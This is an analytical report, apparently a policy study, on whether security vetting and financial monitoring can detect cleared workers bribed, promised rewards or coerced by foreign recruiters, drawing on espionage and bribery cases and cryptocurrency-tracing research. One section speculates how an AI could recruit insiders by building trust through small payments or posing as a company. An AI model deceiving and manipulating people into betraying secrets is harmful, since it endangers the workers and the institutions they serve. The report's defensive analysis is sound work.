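In a criminal case, American investigators can get an exchange's records with a subpoena or search warrant. Section 3162, which lets agencies request a cleared worker's financial records, probably covers exchanges as it does payment apps, but only in its three situations. An exchange abroad may have no duty to answer an American request. Even governments with strong intelligence services rely on exchanges and tracing firms. Paul Landes, head of Israel's National Bureau for Counter Terror Financing, told Fortune (2023) that his bureau had needed the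 exchange Binance and the tracing firm Chainalysis to confirm its intelligence and freeze money linked to Hezbollah.

### How accurate the grouping is

Researchers rarely know who owns an address, so they have trouble checking whether addresses have been grouped correctly. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* criticized many studies of new grouping rules for describing the resulting groups without measuring their accuracy.

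One known error is grouping addresses that belong to different owners. Earlier research, reviewed in *The Complex Community Structure of the Bitcoin Address Correspondence Network* (2021), found that the change rule tends to combine separate groups into giant ones. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) found a similar problem on another currency's ledger and suggested that false links may have produced its largest groups. But it also found that, with two rules applied together, three-quarters of the groups contained a single address that the rules had not linked to any other.

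*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a better test, which uses 500 transactions at a time from about 100,000 addresses with known owners. The test checks whether a method groups addresses that have the same owner and keeps the others apart. But it leaves out individuals' addresses, which matter most in vetting. A bribed worker may make only two or three payments, far fewer than the thousands an exchange makes in a regular pattern.

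The most encouraging figure concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) compared its list of ransom addresses with a second tracing firm's labels and found that only 8 of 1,013 (0.8 percent) looked like mistakes. The comparison would miss any errors the two firms shared. The 0.8 percent is the share of flagged addresses that were probably innocent. An agency screening its whole workforce would need to know what share of innocent addresses the software flags, which could be very different.

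Small payments can also be hard to detect. *RiskTagger* (2025) tested an AI system that rates accounts for money laundering risk, which agreed with human experts on 95 of 113 accounts. The system rated five accounts as harmless that the experts considered low risk, all involving tiny or zero-value transfers. A bribe of a few hundred dollars would be larger than those transfers but still small compared with the laundering that such systems mainly look for.

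### The dispute in United States v. Sterlingov

The courts have examined tracing software most closely in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools many customers' coins to hide where each came from. The government's experts used Chainalysis's Reactor software to group some of the transactions.

Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known error rate and whether the field accepts it, according to Money Laundering News (2024). The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out that official notes on the evidence rule advise judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

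Accounting Today reported that Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, argued that Chainalysis could neither state an error rate for Reactor nor cite peer-reviewed research on its accuracy. The defence also called Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a tracing firm owned by Mastercard. She described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees such firms, according to Fortune (2024). Still had a commercial interest in criticising a rival, but the lack of a standards body is a fair criticism of the whole industry, including her own firm.

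Chainalysis defended the software and responded in a court filing (Chainalysis, 2023) to the defence's request for an expert to inspect the source code. At the court's urging, the government gave the defence a more detailed account of Reactor's grouping rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the following month.

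On appeal, the defence also challenged an FBI method that linked accounts through overlapping internet addresses. At a hearing in May 2026, one judge repeatedly asked what statistical basis the method had, according to Index.vn. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough (Keely, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

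Prosecutors can therefore use this kind of evidence in court, but the ruling doesn't provide the missing error rate. A court considers whether tracing can help a jury judge one defendant, whose lawyers can challenge the evidence. An agency screening millions of workers would have to act on thousands of unchallenged results, and would need to know in advance how many were likely to be wrong.

### Where tracing weakens

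Some cryptocurrencies hide the sender, the recipient or the amount, which leaves analysts much less to trace. Mixers weaken the link between payer and recipient on an ordinary ledger. Exchanges that don't check identity may not have a customer's name to give investigators.

The trail also becomes less certain when money moves between cryptocurrencies, because an analyst has to match a payment that leaves one ledger with a payment that appears on another. *LOCARD* (2026) tested an AI system on transfers from Bitcoin to Ethereum. The system ranked the correct match first in 15 percent of cases and among its top ten in 72 percent. A simple rule did exactly as well. At least nine of the ten candidates would be false leads, so an investigator would need other evidence about a suspect to identify the right one, if it is there.

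Investigators can also trace a payment all the way to a wallet without learning who owns it, if the recipient never exchanges the coins for ordinary money. If a worker leaves $20,000 in a wallet, exchanges have no transaction to report, and checks for unexplained affluence fail because the worker hasn't bought a new car or house.

If a worker waits five years to sell the coins they were paid, the original payment will still be on the ledger. JCFA, an Israeli research organisation, points out that once investigators have identified a wallet, tracing lets them look back through its history. Banks don't keep statements forever, so for old payments a public ledger may be the better source.

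### From a known worker to an unknown payment

All of these methods start from an address, but DCSA starts with a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, none of which appears on the ledger. Even if a worker handed over a full list of addresses, officials would see which addresses had sent payments but not who owned them. A $1,000 payment from a recruiter looks the same as one from a friend repaying a loan. Officials therefore need outside records to connect the worker to an address and the payment to a recruiter.

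American exchanges count as money transmitters, so they must file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Treasury, which vetting staff can find by searching for the worker. (Currency transaction reports cover cash, so a large cryptocurrency deposit doesn't trigger one.) An exchange can also compare incoming payments with lists of hostile addresses, an advantage over a bank that sees only an unfamiliar company name. In July 2026, Israel imposed sanctions on 37 wallets that it attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the NBCTF's *Defense Minister Israel Katz imposed sanctions on dozens of cryptocurrency wallets* (2026). A deposit from one of those wallets would be suspicious regardless of the customer's explanation.

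Such lists contain errors and gaps. SpaceWar reported that Elliptic could not confirm that the wallets in an earlier Israeli seizure order belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. Elliptic warned that some might belong to cryptocurrency services that handle payments for many customers, in which case an honest person could receive money from a listed address. The 37 wallets were also meant to fund Hezbollah, and Iran may pay its recruits from other wallets.

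Suppose that one in ten of the roughly four million clearance holders uses an exchange (an invented share), and that screening wrongly links one honest user in 1,000 to a hostile address. The screening would flag about 400 honest workers. If all 40 bribed workers in the earlier base-rate example were paid in cryptocurrency and the screening caught every one, about one flag in eleven would be correct. That is much better than one correct alert in 18,000, but it assumes that the exchanges have a complete list of recruiters' addresses, which no government has.

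Tax records do little to help vetting staff trace cryptocurrency payments. American exchanges report customers' cryptocurrency sales from 2025 onwards to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1099-DA. The form shows the sale proceeds but not who sent the customer the coins, and it omits coins the customer still holds. The tax code's confidentiality rule also keeps vetting staff from seeing the form. The duty to declare certain foreign wallets could give officials an address to trace, but a corrupt worker can leave the wallet undeclared.

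A wallet seized from an arrested recruiter provides the strongest link. Investigators can use it to look for other recruits much as they would use a payment app account, but the ledger shows every payment from the wallet, so they need the exchanges only for the names. Counterintelligence agencies should pass any match with a cleared worker to DCSA at once. A worker's wallet can also be useful, though usually only as evidence. In an Israeli case against people accused of abusing their official positions, investigators seized cryptocurrency wallets and cash worth more than 50 million shekels, according to Calcalist, but they were already investigating the suspects.

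### What exposed Jonathan Toebbe

The FBI paid Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer with an active clearance, $100,000 in cryptocurrency, so his case is not the success for tracing that it is sometimes taken to be. In April 2020 Toebbe sent a foreign government a sample of secret information on nuclear-powered warships and offered to sell more, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and spouse arrested on espionage-related charges* (2021). USNI News (2022) reported that the country gave his package to the FBI, and an undercover agent took over the correspondence.

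The agent paid Toebbe $10,000 on 8 June 2021 to show good faith. After Toebbe left a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich at an agreed spot, the agent paid him another $20,000, and later $70,000 for a second card. On 9 October 2021, the FBI arrested him and his wife, Diana, who had acted as a lookout. His sentence was 232 months and hers was 262, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

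The foreign government exposed Toebbe by giving his package to the FBI months before any money moved. If it had accepted his offer, the FBI would have had no package, address or undercover agent. The payments helped the FBI gain his trust and prove the sale, but they don't show whether vetting would have detected $100,000 from a real buyer.

### What exposed Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran's recruitment of Israelis is a better test, because the payments are real and there are many of them. *Spy Versus Spy* (Boches and Levitt, 2025) counts 31 cases since 2013 in which Israelis carried out plots for Iran, 20 of which involved payment, usually in cryptocurrency. The number has grown quickly since. *Jewish American charged in Israel with spying for Iran* (Yosef and Liebermann, 2026) puts the total indicted since 2023 at 60 or more. Money changers handled some of the payments, according to Ynet's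 *Small jobs, quick cash*.

Most recruits were young and poor, and none had access to classified information, according to a Haaretz investigation summarised in New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026). The charges against several soldiers contradict the claim about access. Prosecutors say that Raz Cohen, a reservist in the Iron Dome air defence system, sent his handler 27 pictures and videos of how the system works and received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency (All Israel News, *Israeli Iron Dome soldier charged with spying for Iran*). Another soldier, charged in October 2026, had allegedly been in contact with Iranian agents for about a year (Fabian, *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency*).

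Neither report explains what exposed the soldier. In the cases where something is known, it was usually behaviour or communications:

- One cell spied on military sites for about two years. The authorities noticed its members only when they began watching a senior military figure whom Iran had told them to kill.
- Police arrested two brothers who had received more than 100,000 shekels (roughly $30,000) after "intelligence received" the previous month, according to Ynet's *Israeli brothers arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran for crypto payments*. The police did not reveal its source. The brothers had given Iran the names of supposed Mossad agents. None of these people were agents, and some did not exist.
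- Investigators found a Tel Aviv man's contact with Iran in his communications and on his laptop, according to Iran International's *Israel arrests man allegedly paid in crypto to spy for Iran* (2025). What first made them suspect him is unclear.

TRM Labs speculated in *Three Israeli Citizens Arrested for Spying on Behalf of Iran* that data from a hacked exchange had led to the arrest of some earlier recruits, but it acknowledged that it had no direct evidence. The idea is plausible, since an exchange's files would connect payments with names, but it comes from a company that sells tracing. Israel's security service has good reason to hide such a method, so its silence doesn't show whether the idea is right.

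Investigators may identify a recruit faster from the recruiter's own files than from the ledger. According to his indictment, Eli Lavon, an American student in Jerusalem, received about $1,379 for tasks that included filming a grocery store, and he sent his handler a selfie with a picture of his passport. Anyone who obtained the handler's messages would have had his name without tracing the payments.

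### What exposed the bribed Coinbase contractors

Criminals bribed some of the overseas support staff of Coinbase, the largest American exchange, to hand over customers' data. These staff were not cleared workers, but they had the everyday access to valuable information that a recruiter wants from one. At least two worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. Fortune (2025) reported that a lawsuit alleges one TaskUs employee in India began stealing data in September 2024.

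Accounts differ on who first noticed the breach. Coinbase's own monitoring had detected staff opening customer data without a business reason, according to BeyondMachines' *Coinbase reports data breach caused by support agents*. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs*, found that TaskUs caught an employee photographing her screen in January 2025 and then told Coinbase. According to a regulatory filing cited by Fortune (2025), Coinbase had discovered a theft less than a month before TaskUs dismissed staff that January. Both firms could have noticed separately. The criminals demanded $20 million on 11 May, months after the first discovery.

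In each account, the workers were caught because of how they handled the data. Nobody reported that a payment had led to them, even though the victim was a cryptocurrency company. The bribes may have been modest, which would help explain this, because the support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to White. An employer that logs which files each worker opens can catch this kind of theft while the worker is still at the desk, however the worker is paid.

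## Payment through companies, relatives and later rewards

Continuous vetting mostly finds records in the worker's own name. A recruiter may instead pay a company or the worker's wife, or promise the worker a reward after retirement. These arrangements also leave records, but often in other people's names or after the checks have stopped.

The table sets out the main cases. The time runs from the first known payment or promise to the arrest.

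| Case | Reward | Time until arrest | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Mallory, former CIA officer | $25,000 | About three months | Undeclared cash on his return from China |
| Ron Hansen, former military intelligence officer | More than $800,000 | About four years | An officer he tried to recruit reported him |
| Jun Wei Yeo's American recruits | $1,000 to $2,000 or more for a report | About four years, until Yeo's own arrest | Not disclosed |
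| Admiral Robert Burke | A job at $500,000 a year, plus stock options | Almost three years | A former partner's complaint |
| Aldrich Ames's money in Moscow | $900,000, on top of what he had already received | At least four years | A long search for the source of the CIA's losses |

### Fees from a consultancy

A bribe paid as a consultancy fee can be well documented and still look like lawful freelance income. If the company pays the worker directly, the worker's bank statement shows the date, the amount and the company's name, and there may also be an invoice. If the worker runs a consulting business, the fee may go into the business's account, which a search under the worker's name could miss.

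Kevin Mallory had run his own consulting firm since 2012, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA officer gets 20 years in prison for selling secrets* (2019). In March and April 2017 he travelled to Shanghai to meet a man who claimed to work for a Chinese think tank. Mallory concluded that the man was an intelligence officer, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, but still sold him secrets. That May, he wrote to the man, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019).

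Mallory's business could have given him an innocent explanation for a bank deposit. But the Associated Press' *‘My object is to be paid’* reports that his scheme began to fail when he returned from Shanghai with $16,500 in undeclared cash. He also let the FBI examine a phone that his contact had given him for secret messages. Analysts found that he had prepared at least five classified documents to send and had sent at least two.

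Money helped to expose Mallory, but at the border, where the rules on declaring cash apply to any traveller. Continuous vetting could not have caught him, because his clearance had ended in October 2012.

Ron Hansen, a former case officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), received far more. Chinese intelligence began recruiting him in early 2014. Courthouse News reported that he made more than $800,000 over four years by selling information and technology, and ClearanceJobs (2019) reported that some of the money came by electronic transfer. That is about $200,000 a year, many times the $14,000 gap that the earlier test for unexplained money would flag. But the test can flag only people who are being checked, and Hansen had no clearance by the time he was arrested.

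Hansen had been meeting Chinese agents for about two years when, in May 2016, he began asking a serving DIA officer for secrets and offered to sell them to the Chinese. The officer reported him and then worked with the FBI as a secret source, according to the Justice Department's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*. FBI agents searched Hansen's hotel room in 2016 and arrested him in June 2018. IRS Criminal Investigation worked on the case, so financial records may well have helped to prove it.

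Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, used a fake consultancy to find recruits. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which sets out facts that Yeo agreed to, he created the firm in about 2018 and advertised jobs there. More than 400 people sent résumés. By his account, 90 percent of them were American military and government personnel with clearances. He passed the interesting résumés to his handlers.

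Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people with valuable access. His handlers told him to find out whether they were unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. One recruit, a civilian on an Air Force fighter programme, had confided that he was in financial trouble. A State Department employee with similar problems wrote a report on a member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, and a court later sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

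### What an ownership register could show

An ownership register lists the people who own or control each company. A vetting official could search it for a worker's name and find a business the worker had not declared. An investigator could also look up a company that had paid a worker and see who owned or controlled it.

In the known cases, a register of company owners would have added little. Mallory ran his consulting firm openly. So did James Fondren, and a list of owners would not have named his only client, the man who passed him Chinese money. A register might even have misled Yeo's recruits. Yeo had borrowed the name of a prominent American consulting firm, so anyone who looked it up would have found a real company with real owners, and calling that company would have been a better check.

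The usefulness of an ownership register also depends heavily on who has to file. If domestic companies are exempt, officials cannot use the register to learn who owns a shell company formed at home. If it omits citizens' names, it will not connect an American worker to a company abroad. Even a complete register shows only ownership, so officials would still need bank records to see the payments.

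A company register is more likely to help once investigators have identified one front company. They can look up its owner and the owner's other companies, then ask banks whom those companies have paid. In the suspected recruitment network that Max Lesser found, the visible clues were Chinese website registrations and copied articles. A register might have shown whether the firms named on the sites existed.

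### Benefits to relatives and friends

Yeo paid one recruit, an Army officer assigned to the Pentagon, through the officer's wife. The officer wrote a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo transferred at least $2,000 to the wife's bank account. Her bank had a record of the payment, but she was not the cleared worker, and her husband's consent did not cover an account in her name alone.

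An investigator who examined the whole household would not have noticed the money either. The payment was less than a third of the $7,000 that the earlier example assumed as the typical error in estimating a household's yearly spending. Checking household finances works much better for large benefits. If a recruiter gave a worker's wife $90,000 and the couple bought a boat with it, the boat would be just as hard to explain as if the worker had received the money.

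The officer's contact with Yeo was easier to recognise than the payment. The two men met several times, and the officer confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo's handlers wanted classified documents from the officer, which suggests he held a clearance. If he did, SEAD 3 probably required him to report the meetings, because he had exchanged personal information with a foreign national. That duty applies no matter who receives the money. A report could have reached security officials before November 2019, when Yeo flew to the United States planning to ask the officer for classified material. Law enforcement stopped Yeo at the airport and arrested him before he could ask.

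Investigators who start from the payer can also find payments to relatives. One of Yeo's handlers gave him a bank card for paying his American contacts. Records from such a card could lead investigators to several recruits at once, including those whose relatives received the money. Investigators would then have to match each recipient to a cleared worker. This is easier for a spouse than for a friend, because the security questionnaire already names the spouse.

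Intermediaries can also hide the source of money that does reach the worker. According to the State Department's inspector general, a building contractor named Moayedi paid a department employee named Salehi $60,000 in three instalments. He had raised his bid for a project in Bermuda by nearly $1 million and won it at $6.3 million. Because he paid through intermediaries, Salehi's own records would not have clearly identified him as the source. She also left the money off her financial disclosure form. An official with legal access to her bank records could have found the omission by comparing her deposits with the form, even without knowing who was behind the payments.

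Relatives, partners and friends can also be witnesses. They may know about a benefit that no database connects to the worker, and they may stop being loyal. In Admiral Burke's case, someone who had been close to him went to the authorities.

### Rewards promised for later

A promised reward leaves no financial record until the recruiter delivers it. There may be messages, a diary entry or a draft job offer, but the worker's bank balance and credit report don't change.

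Robert Burke commanded the Navy's forces in Europe and most of Africa. In July 2021 he met the two chief executives of Next Jump, a training company that had lost an earlier Navy contract. According to the Justice Department's *Retired U.S. Navy Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Scheme*, Burke agreed to steer a new contract to the company in exchange for a job. That December he ordered his staff to award the company a $355,000 contract. He retired in 2022 and joined Next Jump that October at a salary of $500,000, with 100,000 stock options.

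No salary could have appeared in Burke's account for the first 15 months. When the payments began, they came from a named employer and had an obvious explanation, so a search for unexplained affluence would have found nothing. Burke resigned in January 2023 (Stars and Stripes, 2025). He later had to forfeit the roughly $87,000 in salary he had collected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Retired Four-Star Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Case* (2025).

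Burke's job with the company was not suspicious in itself, since more than 80 percent of retired four-star officers go to work in the defence industry, according to Responsible Statecraft. An alert for every one who joined a military supplier would flag most of them. The useful evidence was the order of the job talks and the contract award. Burke had falsely implied that the talks began months after the award, and he left their true timing off his ethics forms.

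A woman who had had an affair with Burke reported the allegations to the authorities after the relationship ended, according to *Rare Corruption Case Against 4-Star Admiral Runs Headlong into Lover's Testimony Issues* (2024). His lawyers attacked her credibility, citing a divorce court's finding that she had lied. Investigators obtained warrants for mobile phones in October 2023 and made arrests on 31 May 2024, according to Gibson Dunn's *CEOs and Counsel Speak* (2026), a presentation by the two executives' defence lawyers. None of these accounts mentions a vetting alert.

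A jury convicted Burke in May 2025 of bribery, conspiracy, a financial conflict of interest and concealing facts. He received six years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in September 2026 despite finding a potentially prejudicial error in the jury instructions, according to *DC Circ. Affirms Navy Admiral's Convictions, Cites Atty Error* (Lyskawa, 2026). But a jury could not agree on the charges against the executives in 2025, and another jury acquitted them of all charges in May 2026, according to *Jury acquits 2 business executives of bribing Navy admiral for government contract* (Associated Press, 2026). A lawyer for one of them had argued that the job offer was unrelated to the contract.

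These verdicts show how hard it is to prove what a later job was for. Burke's lawyer called it "nonsensical math" to offer a $500,000 job for a contract worth about $350,000. Prosecutors pointed to a second contract, which the Navy never awarded but which one executive had allegedly valued in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the profit margin were 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a $100 million contract would earn $10 million, and a 5 percent chance of winning it would be worth $500,000, a year of Burke's salary. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, told Military.com that there is a "huge gray area" between an explicit bribe and the job that a retiring admiral normally gets.

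Foreign intelligence services also promise later rewards. By 1989, the KGB had set aside $900,000 for Aldrich Ames in Moscow, where no American bank or vetting official could see it. The FBI arrested him in 1994, so for at least four years the money could motivate him without affecting his finances at home.

### What a promise is worth

The worker has to believe that the recruiter will pay. Once the worker has handed over the secret, a recruiter who wants nothing more can save money by disappearing, and the worker can hardly complain to a court. The value of a promise today is roughly:

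value today = q × R ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

Here R is the promised reward, q is the worker's estimate of the chance of receiving it, t is the number of years until payment, and d is the yearly rate at which the worker discounts future money.

Suppose a worker would accept $10,000 today, but a recruiter wants to pay in three years instead. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the recruiter must promise about $13,300 if the worker is certain of being paid, about $14,800 if the worker sees a 90 percent chance of payment, and about $53,200 if the worker sees a 25 percent chance. A recruiter without a reputation for paying must therefore promise far more, and a very large offer from a stranger may make the worker suspicious.

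A state intelligence service can earn a worker's trust by paying well at the start, as the KGB did with Ames. It also has reason to keep its promises, because it wants more secrets from the same worker and needs future recruits to believe its offers. A company has a public name and can put a job offer in writing, although doing so creates evidence.

But some people accept promises from recruiters they have little reason to trust. Russia's recruits in Europe often received less than they were promised. Many were young or poor, with less to lose than a mid-career engineer with a clearance, and some may have reasoned that even an unreliable offer was worth the risk.

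A government pension is also a credible promise of later payment. The State Department employee who wrote for Yeo was close to retirement and worried that he would lose his pension if officials found out. That worry did not stop him from taking the money, and it may have made him less willing to report Yeo afterwards.

### Whether an AI could make itself believed

None of the recruiters in these cases was an AI, so the answer has to be inferred from how people come to trust a promise.

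An AI might persuade a worker to trust its promise of later payment by first keeping smaller promises. A writer who has been paid on time for ten reports has good reason to expect payment for the eleventh, and may not care who or what the client is. An AI could also pose as someone else, such as a company, so that the worker would judge the company's promise instead of the AI's. Yeo's recruits believed he had clients in Asia, and his applicants believed they were writing to a consulting firm.

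There is more reason to doubt that an AI could recruit a worker by promising a large reward in the distant future. A worker who knows that the recruiter is an AI has to consider whether it will still be running and control any money in five years, and why it would pay once the job was done. A state has officials and institutions that outlast a single operation, while an AI acting alone may have no successor that would honor its promise. An impostor could also imitate the AI's messages. If the AI posed as a company, a careful worker might check the company before giving up a career.

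Workers would therefore probably believe an AI that promised a few hundred dollars next week, but much less often one that promised a large payment after retirement. This helps defenders a little, because an unknown recruiter has to pay something early to earn trust. An early payment leaves a record while the worker is still in the job and gives the worker something definite to report.

### Conflict-of-interest filings

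Officials in many posts must declare outside interests and discussions about future jobs on a form. The form could have revealed Burke's plans before the Navy awarded the contract, if he had filled it in truthfully. He had been the Navy's chief ethics officer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2025), and the judge did not accept that he was unaware of his duties. His omissions helped prosecutors convict him of concealment, for which he received a five-year sentence, to run at the same time as the six years for bribery.

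The forms would help detect more deals if companies had to file too. A company bidding for a contract could certify whether it had discussed a job with anyone who might influence the award, and the agency could automatically compare its answer with the worker's. Both could lie to hide a deal, but each would depend on the other to keep lying, and one honest employee in the company's personnel department could expose the deal.

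This reporting would intrude little on privacy, because the government would learn only about job talks with its own suppliers. The main harm would be to honest officials whose managers found out they were thinking of leaving, so an ethics office outside the officials' chain of command should hold the filings. The filings would be much less useful against foreign recruiters, because a front company like Yeo's doesn't bid for contracts and would have no reason to file.

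### Limits on later jobs

A ban on working for certain companies after leaving government directly targets the reward. A waiting period does less. By the formula above, a two-year delay reduces the value of a promised job by only about 17 percent at a 10 percent discount rate, though it also gives the company two years to change its mind.

A ban tied to the official's own work would be better than one on the whole defence industry. If Burke had been permanently barred from working for any company whose contract he had promoted, Next Jump's job offer would have been worth nothing to him. The rule would have to cover informal influence, because a ban limited to the people who sign contracts would miss the most senior officials. Burke's lawyer argued that the admiral had no power to grant the contract, but Huntley pointed out that subordinates treat even a four-star officer's casual remark as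 an order.

Such a rule requires hardly any new personal data, since the agency can compare a person's new employer with its contract files. But it limits people's freedom to choose their work, and some specialists may have few other places to work. A limited ban seems justified for senior officials, but not for an engineer who once commented on a supplier's design.

### Checks after departure

Continuous vetting ends when a worker leaves the cleared post, but what the worker knows can stay valuable for years. The worker's consent to requests for bank records lasts three years longer. In Mallory's case, it would have expired in October 2015, about 17 months before his first known trip to Shanghai. A five-year extension would have covered both trips. Officials would still have needed credible evidence before using the consent, and the undeclared cash might have provided it.

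Running the full set of automated checks on everyone who leaves would be hard to justify. Former workers no longer receive anything in return for being watched, and many people who leave the government never handled secrets. Most of the alerts would concern ordinary debts, which matter less once a person has no access.

A narrower and less intrusive duty would require people who held the most sensitive access to report foreign consulting work and trips paid for by foreign clients for five years after leaving. A false answer would be an offence, and the government would not need a continuous feed of their credit data. Mallory would probably have lied about his travel to Shanghai, but someone who had drifted into work for an unknown client might have asked for advice before answering.

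### Household finances

The most intrusive defence would be to check the finances of everyone in a worker's household. If half of the roughly four million clearance holders had a partner without a clearance (a share made up for illustration), routine checks would cover about two million more people who have no access to secrets. Some of these people would be spouses who keep separate accounts for good reasons, such as an unhappy marriage. The checks would still miss friends and adult children living elsewhere.

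The benefit would depend heavily on the size of the bribe. Regular checks of bank accounts could reveal $100,000 given to a spouse, but $2,000 would not stand out from gifts, refunds and freelance fees.

Household checks are best tried among workers who already file the SF-714 disclosure form. An agency that compared these forms with the workers' bank statements could also ask their spouses for a one-time authorisation. A spouse's consent would not be entirely free if the worker's job depended on it, so a refusal should lead to questions for the worker and never to an automatic loss of access. For other families, investigators should wait until they have evidence against the worker before seeking a relative's records through a court.

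## Coercion, blackmail and ideology, where no money changes hands

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while working as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and said she would have refused any payment. She is far from unusual, since money was the main motive for only 37 percent of the people in Herbig's database who began spying after 1990.

A recruiter who doesn't pay can threaten a worker or the worker's relatives, blackmail the worker over a secret, appeal to a conviction or grievance, or mislead the worker about who the work is for. The table lists five recent cases. No recruiter is known to have approached Snowden, Teixeira or Laatsch, but their cases still help show whether vetting can detect an unpaid insider.

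| Person | Motive | What financial monitoring could have shown | What exposed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes, DIA analyst | Anger at American policy in Latin America | A repaid student debt | A colleague's suspicion, which an investigator remembered four years later |
| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor | Objection to mass surveillance | No known payment | He named himself |
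| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | A wish to impress online friends | No known payment | The documents spread online |
| David Slater, Air Force civilian employee | An apparent online romance | No known payment | Not disclosed |
| Nathan Laatsch, DIA computer specialist | Disagreement with the administration | No payment | A tip to the FBI |

### Threats to the worker or relatives

A threat works best where American authorities can't protect the person under threat, so a foreign state may threaten a worker's parents or siblings who live under its control. The worker may also fear that reporting the threat will lead the state to carry it out.

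William Sebold, a naturalised American who had worked in aircraft plants in the United States, went to Germany in 1939 to visit his mother. German officials pressed him to spy, and he agreed because he feared for himself and his family there. But before he sailed home, he told the American consulate in Cologne about the recruitment. The FBI ran him as a double agent, and his work helped convict 33 members of a German spy ring.

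Modern vetting would have recorded Sebold's German relatives from his security questionnaire and his trip from his travel report. Under the foreign influence guideline, an adjudicator could have considered the risk before anyone threatened him. But many cleared workers have family abroad, and these records don't change when someone threatens a worker. The FBI learned of the threat to Sebold because he trusted an official enough to speak. Agencies should tell workers with relatives in hostile countries whom to call, and explain that reporting a threat counts in their favour.

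### Blackmail over a secret

A blackmailer needs a fact that the worker badly wants to hide, such as an affair, a crime or a debt. Doing the blackmailer a first favour often makes things worse, because the worker then has a security breach to hide as well. Workers must report blackmail, but a report may reveal the secret they are trying to keep.

The worker's finances may not change at all if the blackmailer wants only access, but a debt alert can catch the case by accident if the blackmailer also wants money. The worker in the earlier example takes home $80,000 a year and spends $68,000. A demand for $2,000 a month would use up the $12,000 the worker normally saves each year and take another $12,000 a year from existing savings. With $18,000 in the bank, the worker could pay for 18 months before missing a bill. A worker who has no savings and spends everything they earn might miss one within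 weeks.

If a worker missed payments because of a blackmailer's demands, the alert would look like one for any other late payment. A reviewer who only arranged a repayment plan would not stop the blackmail, and might free up money for the next demand. It would be better to ask where the money went, especially if the worker's pay is steady and nothing obvious explains the debt.

Agencies can also make secrets less useful to a blackmailer. Executive Order 12968 bars officials from drawing a negative inference solely from a worker's sexual orientation or from mental health counselling. A worker who knows this has less to fear from exposure at work, although a blackmailer can still threaten to tell a spouse.

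### Conviction and grievance

Montes's political opinions led to her recruitment. As a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at the Justice Department, she openly criticized American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In 1984 a fellow student who was secretly working for Cuba asked her to help some friends translate news articles about Nicaragua, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The "friends" were actually a Cuban intelligence official. Over dinner in New York that December she agreed to help, and by the following March she had secretly traveled to Cuba. She joined the DIA in September 1985.

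The Cubans kept her loyalty by treating her as a partner. She decided which information to pass on and refused to meet in parts of Washington where she feared street crime. She told investigators that she felt "morally rewarded".

Montes lived frugally and owned one modest flat. The only money she is known to have received from Cuba paid off her student debt and bought equipment for spying. She reported on her 1991 reinvestigation form that she had settled her debt to Johns Hopkins. The repayment would probably have counted in her favour if an automated check had detected it.

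Montes gave a more useful sign in the same reinvestigation when she admitted that she had given false information about her past when applying to the DIA. A reviewer noted her tendency to "twist the truth", but the deception was six years old and she kept her access. The next reinvestigation, completed in March 1997, raised no concerns.

In Federal News Network's *A better way for government to identify red flags, warning signs*, an executive at the credit bureau TransUnion named Montes and Snowden among the cases that continuous evaluation would in theory help to prevent. His company sells the data for such checks. He cited a pilot programme in which 21.7 percent of 3,370 people had unreported derogatory information. This is good evidence that automated checks find hidden problems, but Montes's student debt would not have exposed her, because she paid it off and told investigators so.

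A grievance can also develop long after the government has granted a clearance. Laatsch joined the DIA in 2019 and worked in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who may be leaking secrets. In March 2025 the FBI learned of an email offering secrets to a friendly foreign government, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). The writer said he did not "agree or align with the values of this administration". An FBI agent posed as an official of that government. Laatsch asked the agent for citizenship and said he did not need "material compensation".

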